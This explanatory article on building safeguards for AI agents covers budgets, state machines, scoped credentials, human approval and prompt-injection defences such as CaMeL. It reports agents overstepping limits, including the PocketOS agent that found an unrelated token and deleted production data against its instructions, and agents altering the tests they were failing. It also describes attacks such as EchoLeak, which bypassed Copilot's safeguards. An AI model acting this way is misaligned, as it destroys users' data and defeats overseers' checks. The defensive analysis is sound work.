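Khan tested this rule on a retry loop with a budget of two cents. Five existing tools, which either count steps or add up costs after each call, exceeded the budget in all 30 of their runs. Khan's own program, which checks before each call, never did. A four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate did equally well, so the timing of the check matters more than the software around it. The budget was so small that one late check was enough to put a run over it. On a budget of $5, a tool that checks after each call would usually overshoot by a much smaller percentage.

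Agents that work in parallel need a shared budget counter that only one of them can change at a time. Otherwise, two agents can each read that $1 remains and both spend it. In another of Khan's tests, spending exceeded the budget in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter and in none with a protected one.

Checking in advance may lead the harness to refuse work that would have fitted the budget, because Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. The estimate can also be too low for models that reason at length before answering, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit the harness requested.

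The provider's spending limit is a useful backstop if it stops requests. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spend alerts only notify people, while a separate hard limit makes requests fail. Anthropic's limits also make requests fail, with an error message that includes when access resumes. The harness has to treat this error as final, because automatically retrying the request would start another pointless loop. A limit shared by several agents will also stop the ones that are working properly.

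None of these limits covers the refunds themselves. An agent could pay out thousands of dollars while using a few dollars' worth of tokens, so the shop needs separate caps on refunds per ticket and per day.

The check for repeated calls compares each call's tool name and parameters with those of recent calls. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026) notes that this check won't stop ten different searches, which is one reason to cap the calls to each tool as well. The check also needs exceptions for legitimate repetition, such as asking again whether a parcel has arrived. *Agentic AI Control Loops That Survive Production* recommends that a second attempt use a different approach instead of slightly different wording, and that the run escalate when it has no attempts left.

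A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. Normally it is closed and lets calls through. After a set number of failures it opens, and the harness rejects calls immediately. After a pause it lets one test call through, then closes if the call succeeds or opens again if it fails. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, puts a separate breaker on each tool. All agents that use the tool should share its breaker, or a hundred of them will each have to encounter the same failure.

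A breaker alone might not have stopped the agent with the corrupted ledger entry. It would have blocked the broken formatting tool, but the model could have kept trying other ways to repair the record. When a necessary tool is unavailable, the harness should pause the task or hand it over.

The design also needs to define how a run is handed over to a person. The harness should block further side effects, mark the ticket as waiting, and assign it to a named queue. It should show the employee which limit ended the run, which actions took effect (with their reference numbers), which are still waiting, and which have an unknown outcome. These facts should come from the harness's own records, not from the model's closing message. The harness also has to keep the agent from picking up the ticket again while the employee is working on it.

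### The refund agent as a state machine

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and can move only along permitted transitions. For an agent, each state also determines which tools the model can use. The refund agent could look like this:

| State | What happens | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The model reads the ticket and looks up orders, with at most ten calls | Propose, Hand over |
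| Propose | The model fills in a form with the order number, amount and reason | Check |
| Check | Code verifies the customer, the purchase date, the amount and any earlier refunds | Pay, Investigate (once), Hand over |
| Pay | Code issues the refund | Record, Hand over |
| Record | Code updates the customer record | Notify, Hand over |
| Notify | The model drafts the email, and code inserts the amount and reference number and sends it | Closed, Hand over |
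| Hand over | A person takes the ticket | Closed |

The model never calls the refund tool. It can only fill in the form, and the state machine moves to Pay only after the check succeeds. If the model enters order 4471 instead of 4417, the check fails because the order belongs to someone else. But if both orders belong to the same customer and meet the conditions, the wrong refund can still go through, because the state machine enforces the sequence of steps and can't ensure that the model has understood the complaint.

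No path leads back to Pay, so the agent can't decide to refund the kettle again after sending the email. If the payment service doesn't confirm the refund, the code can repeat the request with the same idempotency key, then hand over the ticket if the outcome is still unclear.

An agent with defined states can still loop endlessly. LangGraph, a framework in which developers define an agent's steps and transitions as a graph, accounted for 23 of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, more than any other framework. The refund agent could also alternate between Investigate and Check forever if the table didn't limit it to one return.

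### Fixed workflows and open loops

Some developers think strong models need much less of this structure. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, says he writes loops that prompt Claude instead of prompting it himself. Supporters of open loops argue that programmers can't foresee every situation, and that a rule written for a weaker model may prevent a better one from solving the problem.

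*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that people are giving agents longer tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The data come from OpenAI and don't show how often the agents succeeded, but many users evidently find long, open tasks worth delegating.

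codecentric, a software consultancy, reports problems with such loops in its clients' projects. In an insurance project, an agent correctly implemented a written rule for recalculating premiums but missed dozens of special cases that the insurer's experts took for granted. In several others, agents changed the tests that their code was failing. After four to six weeks of good results, the people reviewing the code became less critical. The company still recommends using loops, with tests that the agent can't alter.

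These are one firm's observations, and not all of them favour fixed workflows. A programmer writing a workflow from the same insurance specification would probably have missed the same special cases. The altered tests are better evidence for control in code, because the agent could change the standard the harness used to check its work.

Evidence from programming also transfers poorly to refunds, because tests and reviewers can usually reject a coding agent's work before it does any harm.

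A fair comparison would give both designs the same model and tasks. The data-analysis experiment by Sun and colleagues comes close. With the same model, an agent whose code enforced cycles of exploring, executing and checking scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code's more open loop. The two systems also differed in other ways. The structured agent could still choose its own method within each cycle, so the result supports checks at fixed points more than it supports a fixed sequence of steps.

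In a fixed workflow, a case that nobody planned for needs either an employee or a new branch, and every branch needs maintenance. A better model can improve the classification and the email, but it can't add a missing step. An open loop handles more of the unplanned cases, but the order of actions and the cost of a run are no longer certain in advance. It is also harder to test, because the next ticket may take a path that no test covered.

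The choice depends partly on what mistakes cost. Suppose an open loop resolves 100 more tickets per thousand than the state machine but also pays ten more wrong refunds of $80 each. If an employee needs ten minutes per ticket, the company saves about 17 hours of work and loses up to $800. That could be a reasonable trade for a company with small refunds and high wages. The loss would be up to $8,000 for the same 17 hours if the refunds were $800 each.

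The state machine above is a compromise, because Investigate is itself a small open loop. With a stronger model, the shop could give Investigate more tools for reading data, allow it more than ten calls, and add a form for replacements. Check and Pay would stay in code.

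## Credentials, permissions and human approval

The refund agent's state machine controls only the actions that pass through the harness. If an agent can also run commands and read files, it may find a key and call the payment service directly. An agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, did something similar with the company's hosting provider in April 2026.

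### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder published an account the next day, Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. It gives this sequence for Friday 24 April:

1. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
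3. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway's software deleted the volume immediately, without a confirmation step, and the volume held the production data.

The agent deleted a production volume without being asked, although its standing instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked why, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence, like the Replit agent's confession, but Railway confirms the main facts. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume.

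The two companies disagree on two points.

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Did narrower tokens exist? | No, every token had full access | Yes, but this one covered the whole account |
| What happened to the backups? | They went with the volume, and the newest usable copy was three months old | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. But it was reasonable at the time for Crane to think the backups were lost. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, PocketOS ran on the three-month-old copy, and Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment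 records and calendars.

Both accounts of the tokens may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace, or a project, and project tokens can be limited to one environment. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted production data. However, Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular kinds of action only under OAuth, a standard way for a user to let another program act on their behalf. If Crane had needed to manage domains in production, a production token might still have been able to delete volumes there. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious.

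Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway then extended the delay to deletions requested by programs (*Changelog #0288*). It also delays the deletion of the backups. For agents, Railway recommends its hosted MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and has the user choose which projects the agent can reach.

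The delay is probably the most useful of these changes because it works whoever sends the request and whatever token they hold, though somebody has to notice the problem within 48 hours. Short-lived tokens deal with forgotten keys like the one in Crane's file, but an agent with a fresh token can still delete the wrong volume. An agent can also pick a wrong target with an approved tool, and wrong targets were among the most common causes of harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Abdelwahab's claim that the hosted server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

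PocketOS was also partly responsible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X blamed the company's set-up because it let an agent working in staging reach live data.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour outage at AWS, the company's cloud division, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

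A spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the event had interrupted one cost-management service. In a statement, Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one region and prompted no customer inquiries. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

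Amazon hasn't denied that Kiro was involved, but called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper's unnamed sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them and that no second person had to approve the changes. Both accounts can be true, because a badly configured role can let a model carry out a destructive step it has chosen. The claim that Kiro chose such a step rests on the unnamed sources. Amazon now requires a colleague's review for access to production.

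### Why a valid credential isn't enough

A hosting company or payment provider checks whether a credential permits a request, but it usually cannot tell whether anyone wanted the action. Most keys for online services are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so the agent's request looked to Railway like one from an ordinary deployment script.

Employees have broad permissions because they do many different jobs, and their employer relies on them to use only what each job needs. An agent that borrows an employee's login gets all those permissions for a single task. Security researchers use the term confused deputy for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The usual remedies are least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs, and a check that the program can't bypass on every access. *Delegation Without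 Trust* (2026) applies both remedies to agents.

The search for another key was also a known pattern. A month before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it goes beyond what the user would approve, and distinguishes this from an honest mistake about what an action will affect. The PocketOS agent seems to have been both overeager and mistaken. A company should therefore assume that an agent may use any credential it can read.

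A production key is safest outside the agent's environment. The agent can run in a container that holds no production keys and has no network route to production systems. If the agent needs to take one action in production, a separate program can hold the key, check the request and forward it, without exposing the key to the model or the commands it runs.

### An identity for the agent

An agent with its own account can have fewer permissions than the employee who started it. The company can also revoke the agent's access without locking the employee out, and its logs will show whether the agent or the employee acted.

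In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) raised basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how companies should issue and revoke its keys. The project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments received and invites more, but there is no finished guidance yet.

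When an agent acts for a particular employee, the service should know about both. An extension of OAuth called Token Exchange can issue a token that records who delegated the work to whom. The permissions should then be the overlap of three sets:

```
permitted = what the employee may do
            AND what the agent may do
            AND what this task needs
```

Suppose an employee may refund up to $500 and the agent up to $200. If the task is to refund $80 for the broken kettle on order 4417, the agent should be able to make only that one refund.

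Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that hands a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. This would need several nested OAuth tokens. Some newer token formats, such as macaroons and Biscuit, suit such chains better because any holder can add restrictions before passing the token on, but nobody can remove them. The refund agent could give a helper a token that only allows it to read order 4417, and the helper couldn't expand it to allow payments.

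### Tokens for one task

Ordinary OAuth permissions are too coarse for agents. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that if a user wants to send $100 to Bob, the bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, not whether it may send that amount to Bob. Adding finer permissions such as "transfer up to $500" helps only a little, because the number of combinations grows quickly and some values aren't known in advance, as when a user asks the agent to transfer a quarter of a bank balance.

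A spending cap limits what an agent can pay, but it doesn't authorize every payment below the limit. If the user asks the agent to pay $100, a cap of $500 doesn't entitle it to pay $499.

Sharma and colleagues propose that each service read the user's task and work out which call to expect. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a transfer to Citi for exactly that amount. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but refers one of $101 to the user. In tests on a benchmark the researchers built, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

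The method works only if services can run language models, the task is unambiguous, and the user has read it carefully. Whoever writes the task must also have the authority to spend the money. That last condition fails at a support desk, where the customer writes the ticket and the money belongs to the shop. There, the shop's code should decide what to permit by checking the order against the returns policy. If the refund is allowed, the code can issue a token for one refund on order 4417, up to $80, valid for ten minutes.

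In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how much the token matters once a model has followed a malicious instruction. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios in which a document, email or other source contained such an instruction. The test software recorded the request each model made after reading the instruction, then submitted the same request under several kinds of token. Reusing the request kept chance differences in the model's choices from being mistaken for effects of the token.

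| Type of token | Share of decisions that led to a harmful action |
|---|---|
| Broad | 8.9% to 37.8%, depending on the model |
| Limited to the task's actions and resources | 0% |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their task, and 1,649 of them took effect under the broad token. The limited tokens blocked them all and refused no legitimate request. Blocking every harmful request is a limited achievement here, because "harmful" meant outside the task's permissions and the limited tokens enforced those same permissions. The experimenter also wrote the limited tokens by hand, which is the difficult part in a real company. The experiment still shows how much damage a broad token allows, at least with small models that follow planted instructions far more readily than current commercial ones.

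Two additions brought no further benefit in this test. The first tied the token to a private key so a thief couldn't use the token without the key, but the scenarios involved no stolen tokens. Requiring the key might not have helped PocketOS either if it had been on the same machine. The second moved the decision to a separate policy program, which raised the typical response time from about 2 milliseconds to between 14 and 24.

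### Limits on the refund agent

The payment service should enforce most of the refund agent's limits, or the shop should enforce them in a small program of its own that is the only software with the payment provider's key. A limit in the prompt may fail for the same reasons Crane's did, and a limit in the harness fails if the agent finds a way around the harness.

| Limit | Example | Mistake it stops |
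|---|---|---|
| Read-only token during the investigation | Tickets and orders | A refund before the check |
| Token for one refund | Order 4417, up to $80, for ten minutes | Refunding another order |
| Fixed destination | The card that paid for the order | Sending money to an outsider |
| Cap per refund | $200 | One very large payment |
| Cap per day | $2,000 for all refunds together | Many small wrong payments |

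The daily cap matters more than it may seem. If a fault led the agent to pay $200 on every ticket, a shop with a thousand tickets a week would lose about $28,600 a day with only the cap per refund. With both caps, the largest loss is easy to work out:

```
largest loss = daily cap × days until someone notices
```

Over a three-day weekend, that comes to $6,000. The shop can set the daily cap a little above its usual refund total and hold any refund that would exceed the cap for an employee. The agent's account must not have permission to change the caps.

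None of these limits can tell whether a customer deserves $80, so some decisions may still need a person.

### Which actions need a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which code first blocks actions on a prohibited list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. Which list an action belongs on depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

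The shop could prohibit the refund agent from paying any card other than the original one. It could allow all reads, updates to the customer record that keep the old value, and refunds below $50 that pass the check. Larger refunds would go to an employee. An email can't be undone, but one that follows a standard template does little damage if sent by mistake, so it doesn't need separate approval.

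Whether an action needs human approval depends as much on the parameters as on the tool. A $10 refund and a $1,000 refund use the same function, so a rule based only on the function's name has to either allow both or require approval for both.

A language model can sort tools into such categories, but it makes mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model classify tools by their descriptions. When Yan simulated rules that banned a category of action, the software missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A company with five tools can instead classify them by hand in an afternoon.

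### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. High rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are routine and deserve approval.

Anthropic tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

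Software practitioners described the same habits in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed complained of having to click something every ten seconds. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones are probably worse.

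Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

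| Method | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 46% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

People who set rules saw fewer prompts but approved more of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. The last row isn't fully comparable, because it leaves out actions that a participant's rules had already allowed or blocked, and because Yan assigned some late recruits to that group without randomising. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that seeing fewer prompts alone makes people pay more attention.

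Anthropic addresses this by having another model review the actions. Its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of those it missed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had no systems of their own at risk. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour in March, mostly because it treated vague instructions as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

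These findings weaken any safety case that relies on human review. An earlier calculation assumed that employees stop 80% of the agent's wrong refunds, which cut a 5% error rate to 1%. If they stopped only 13.6%, about 4.3% of refunds would still go wrong. Support staff who examine refunds all day may do much better than the testers, but the shop shouldn't assume so. It can measure their attention by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong proposal to the queue and having the harness discard it if someone approves it.

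### What the approver has to see

An approval prompt that shows only the next action can hide the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. After reading a malicious note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look correct.

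The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four screens.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact parameters added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
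| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows and included links to the supporting log entries. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from better arrangement could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

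Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The test also made harmful requests easier to catch, because half of all requests were harmful and people soon learned to expect trouble. With the plainest screen, they refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study, where each tester saw one dangerous prompt among many routine ones. The studies differ in other ways too, but people generally find it harder to keep watching for rare errors. In the ROGUE-AI tests, confirmation stopped all the harm because a simulated user read every request.

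Before approving the kettle refund, the employee should see the complaint, the order with its buyer and date, any earlier refunds, the amount, the destination and the rule that allows the refund. As with a handover, these facts should come from the shop's systems, not from the model's summary. The approval should cover only the exact refund on the screen and lapse if the amount or the order number changes.

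### One approval for a set of changes

In the kettle case, an agent that asks for approval before each action would interrupt an employee three times, for the refund, the customer record and the email. If the harness stages the changes, the employee can approve all three together and see that the amount in the email matches the $80 refund. Railway similarly collects changes to its customers' infrastructure in a list, which the user reviews before any of them takes effect.

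The workload differs considerably. The figures below are based on an assumed volume of a thousand tickets a week and the decision times from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

| Approach | Approvals per week | Employee time |
|---|---|---|
| Each action, with a short description | 3,000 | About 14 hours |
| One set per ticket, with the evidence | 1,000 | About 9 hours |
| Only sets with a refund of $50 or more (one ticket in five) | 200 | Under 2 hours |

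People may also examine larger proposals more closely. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a programmer may reject a safe plan to get a different design. A plan is a weaker basis for approval than a staged set of changes. A reviewer could approve the plan "Refund the customer's order", and the agent could then enter the wrong order number, 4471. A staged refund would already contain that number, so the reviewer could catch the error before approving it.

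Very large sets of changes bring back the original problem, since an employee may skim fifty changes as readily as fifty prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming during a task to confirming once at the end. This preference doesn't show that they caught more errors, but it fits the earlier advice to stage one phase of the work at a time.

The employee also needs to be able to reject part of a set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. If the employee rejects only the email's wording, the refund can go ahead while the model writes a new draft. If the employee rejects the refund, the harness must also withdraw the email and the record update, because both describe a payment that will not happen.

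## Untrusted text and third-party tools

Permissions and approvals limit the damage after an agent goes wrong. Sometimes the cause is text from an outsider that the model mistakes for an instruction. The refund agent reads text from outsiders in every ticket, and it may also use tools that another company wrote.

### Three conditions for harm

A conventional program keeps its code separate from its data, so it can store whatever a customer types into a complaint form without treating it as instructions. An agent loop puts instructions and data in the same context, and the model can't always tell them apart. Telling the model to ignore every request in a customer's ticket won't solve this, because the agent's job is to respond to those requests.

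A prompt injection can do serious harm when three conditions hold together:

1. The agent reads text that an outsider can write.
2. It has access to something valuable, such as customer records or money.
3. It can act on the outside world or send data there.

A program that summarises web pages but has no private data or tools can at worst produce a bad summary. The refund agent meets all three conditions because it reads tickets, looks up orders, and sends money and emails.

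### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked. An outsider could email an employee a message containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that message along with internal documents. It could then write a reply that made the employee's app send confidential details to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything.

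*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) traces the leak to the same combination of outside email, access to company content and a way to send data out. Microsoft had safeguards in place, including a classifier for injected instructions and a link filter, but the researchers bypassed each one.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues list it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

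Such leaks could be happening even though no harm has been documented, since a company takes much longer to notice a copied email than a deleted database. In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, researchers used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out private data from an inbox. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company's own monitoring might not have recorded it.

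### Removing one condition

The simplest defence is to remove one of the three conditions, at least in part.

| Condition | Change to the refund agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text | Customers pick the order and the problem from a form | The agent can't handle unusual complaints |
| Valuable access | A token that reaches only this customer's orders | An employee handles cases that involve two accounts |
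| A way to act or send | Refunds go only to the original card, and emails only to the address on the order | An employee handles changed cards and addresses |

After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. A support desk can't do that, because it has to answer outside messages. Restricting where emails can go isn't enough either, because the attacker may be a customer whose address is already approved, and the agent could send another customer's data there. The scoped token from the previous section prevents this, because the agent can't read other customers' records and so can't send them.

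Restricting the agent's network access has a similar weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, injected text can still cause the agent to send sensitive data out in a plausible message. Some agents also need all three conditions to do their jobs, such as one that researches suppliers on the web, compares them with internal contracts and emails the results. These agents need a more selective defence.

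### Separating planning from reading

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

1. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that contains the tool calls.
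2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an email or document, a reading model extracts it. This model has no tools, and its output goes into a variable that the planning model doesn't see.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks the labels and permits or refuses the call.

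For the kettle case, the planning model might write this program:

```
ticket = read_ticket(TICKET_ID)
claim  = reading_model(ticket, "order number and problem")
order  = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
if order.customer == ticket.customer and refund_allowed(order, claim.problem):
    issue_refund(order.number, order.price)
```

Text in the ticket cannot add a step that emails a stranger, but the order number still comes from the ticket, and an attacker could give a false one. The program therefore checks that the customer on the order is the one who wrote the ticket.

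The label checks matter because an attacker can change a value in the plan, such as the recipient of a payment, without changing its steps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 injections of this kind succeeded on one model when the checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. A newer design, RANDORI, came close to perfect security in the same tests without losing usefulness.

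None of these designs can detect a false document. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent is supposed to take the payee from that file, and a forged bill carries the same label as a genuine one. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, four independently built systems all left such cases unsolved. The refund agent has the same problem when a customer lies about a broken kettle.

CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it. If a plan lacks a required approval, it may fail at the last step, after earlier steps have taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the whole program before it runs, using rules such as "no refund before an eligibility check". If some path through the program breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and revises the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

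### Security gained and usefulness lost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often injections succeeded against teams of agents, using 949 attacks for each model and design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL between agents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
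| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, the few attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. The first agent treated the attacker's text as data but included it in a request to the second, which treated the whole request as instructions. Sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read closed this gap.

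On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. If the order lookup shows that the kettle was part of a bundle, an ordinary agent can look up the bundle's terms, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already included that step. In other failures, a tool returned data for the wrong period and the program continued with it.

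Few or no attacks succeeded against the two strongest models without CaMeL, so for those models its overhead looks large for the protection it added. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can adapt. The tests also ran with CaMeL's rules about data turned off, so the results cover only its protection of the plan.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that adapts. Their software rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only how often each version had worked as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adapted ones through. PIGuard also removed so much harmless text that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks.

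CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) also found it significantly slower than simple filters. Progent and ROPE offered a better compromise. Progent limits the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value to the user. Each reduced usefulness by at most 7 points and kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of task. A support desk would need to adapt ROPE because the order number comes from the customer, not the shop.

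Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of defence in the ROGUE-AI tests. When they adapted the attack to the defence, agents caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions (28%) protected by checks on tool calls, but in only 3 of 62 (5%) protected by data-flow tracking.

The wording of the task also affects how often attacks succeed. When the user let a document decide what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list", fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time. For two more precise kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. A shop should therefore ask its agent to decide whether an order qualifies for a refund, rather than to "deal with this ticket".

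### Tools that the agent trusts

These defences assume that the attacker controls data. An installed tool is different because the user chose it and the agent is supposed to follow its description. CaMeL doesn't protect against a malicious description, because its planning model receives tool descriptions directly as trusted information.

A tool can also become malicious after the company has approved it, because whoever controls an MCP server can change the descriptions of its tools. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, reported in March that MCP clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

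Wang and colleagues rebuilt a case of this kind, based on a flaw that Check Point Research had reported in the Cursor coding tool. When approval depended on the tool's name, agents caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions, because the name had stayed the same. When approval depended on a hash of the description, they caused harm in 0 of 16. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the text changes at all. The check is simple:

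```
at approval:
    approved_hash = hash(tool.description)
before each call:
    if hash(tool.description) ≠ approved_hash:
        refuse the call and request a new approval
```

Sixteen sessions is a small sample, but the result doesn't depend on the model detecting anything. The harness will reject a changed description every time, provided it fetches the current description and checks it before the call. A company should also include the parameter list in the hash.

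The hash check can't protect a company that approves a malicious tool in the first place, and it misses changes to the server's code that don't change the description. In another replication, a mail server secretly added a recipient to each message, and GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all 30 repeated sessions. An unchanged description would have passed the hash check every time. To prevent this, a company can run a fixed, reviewed version of the server on its own machines and restrict where that server can connect. The company's mail system can also check the final list of recipients.

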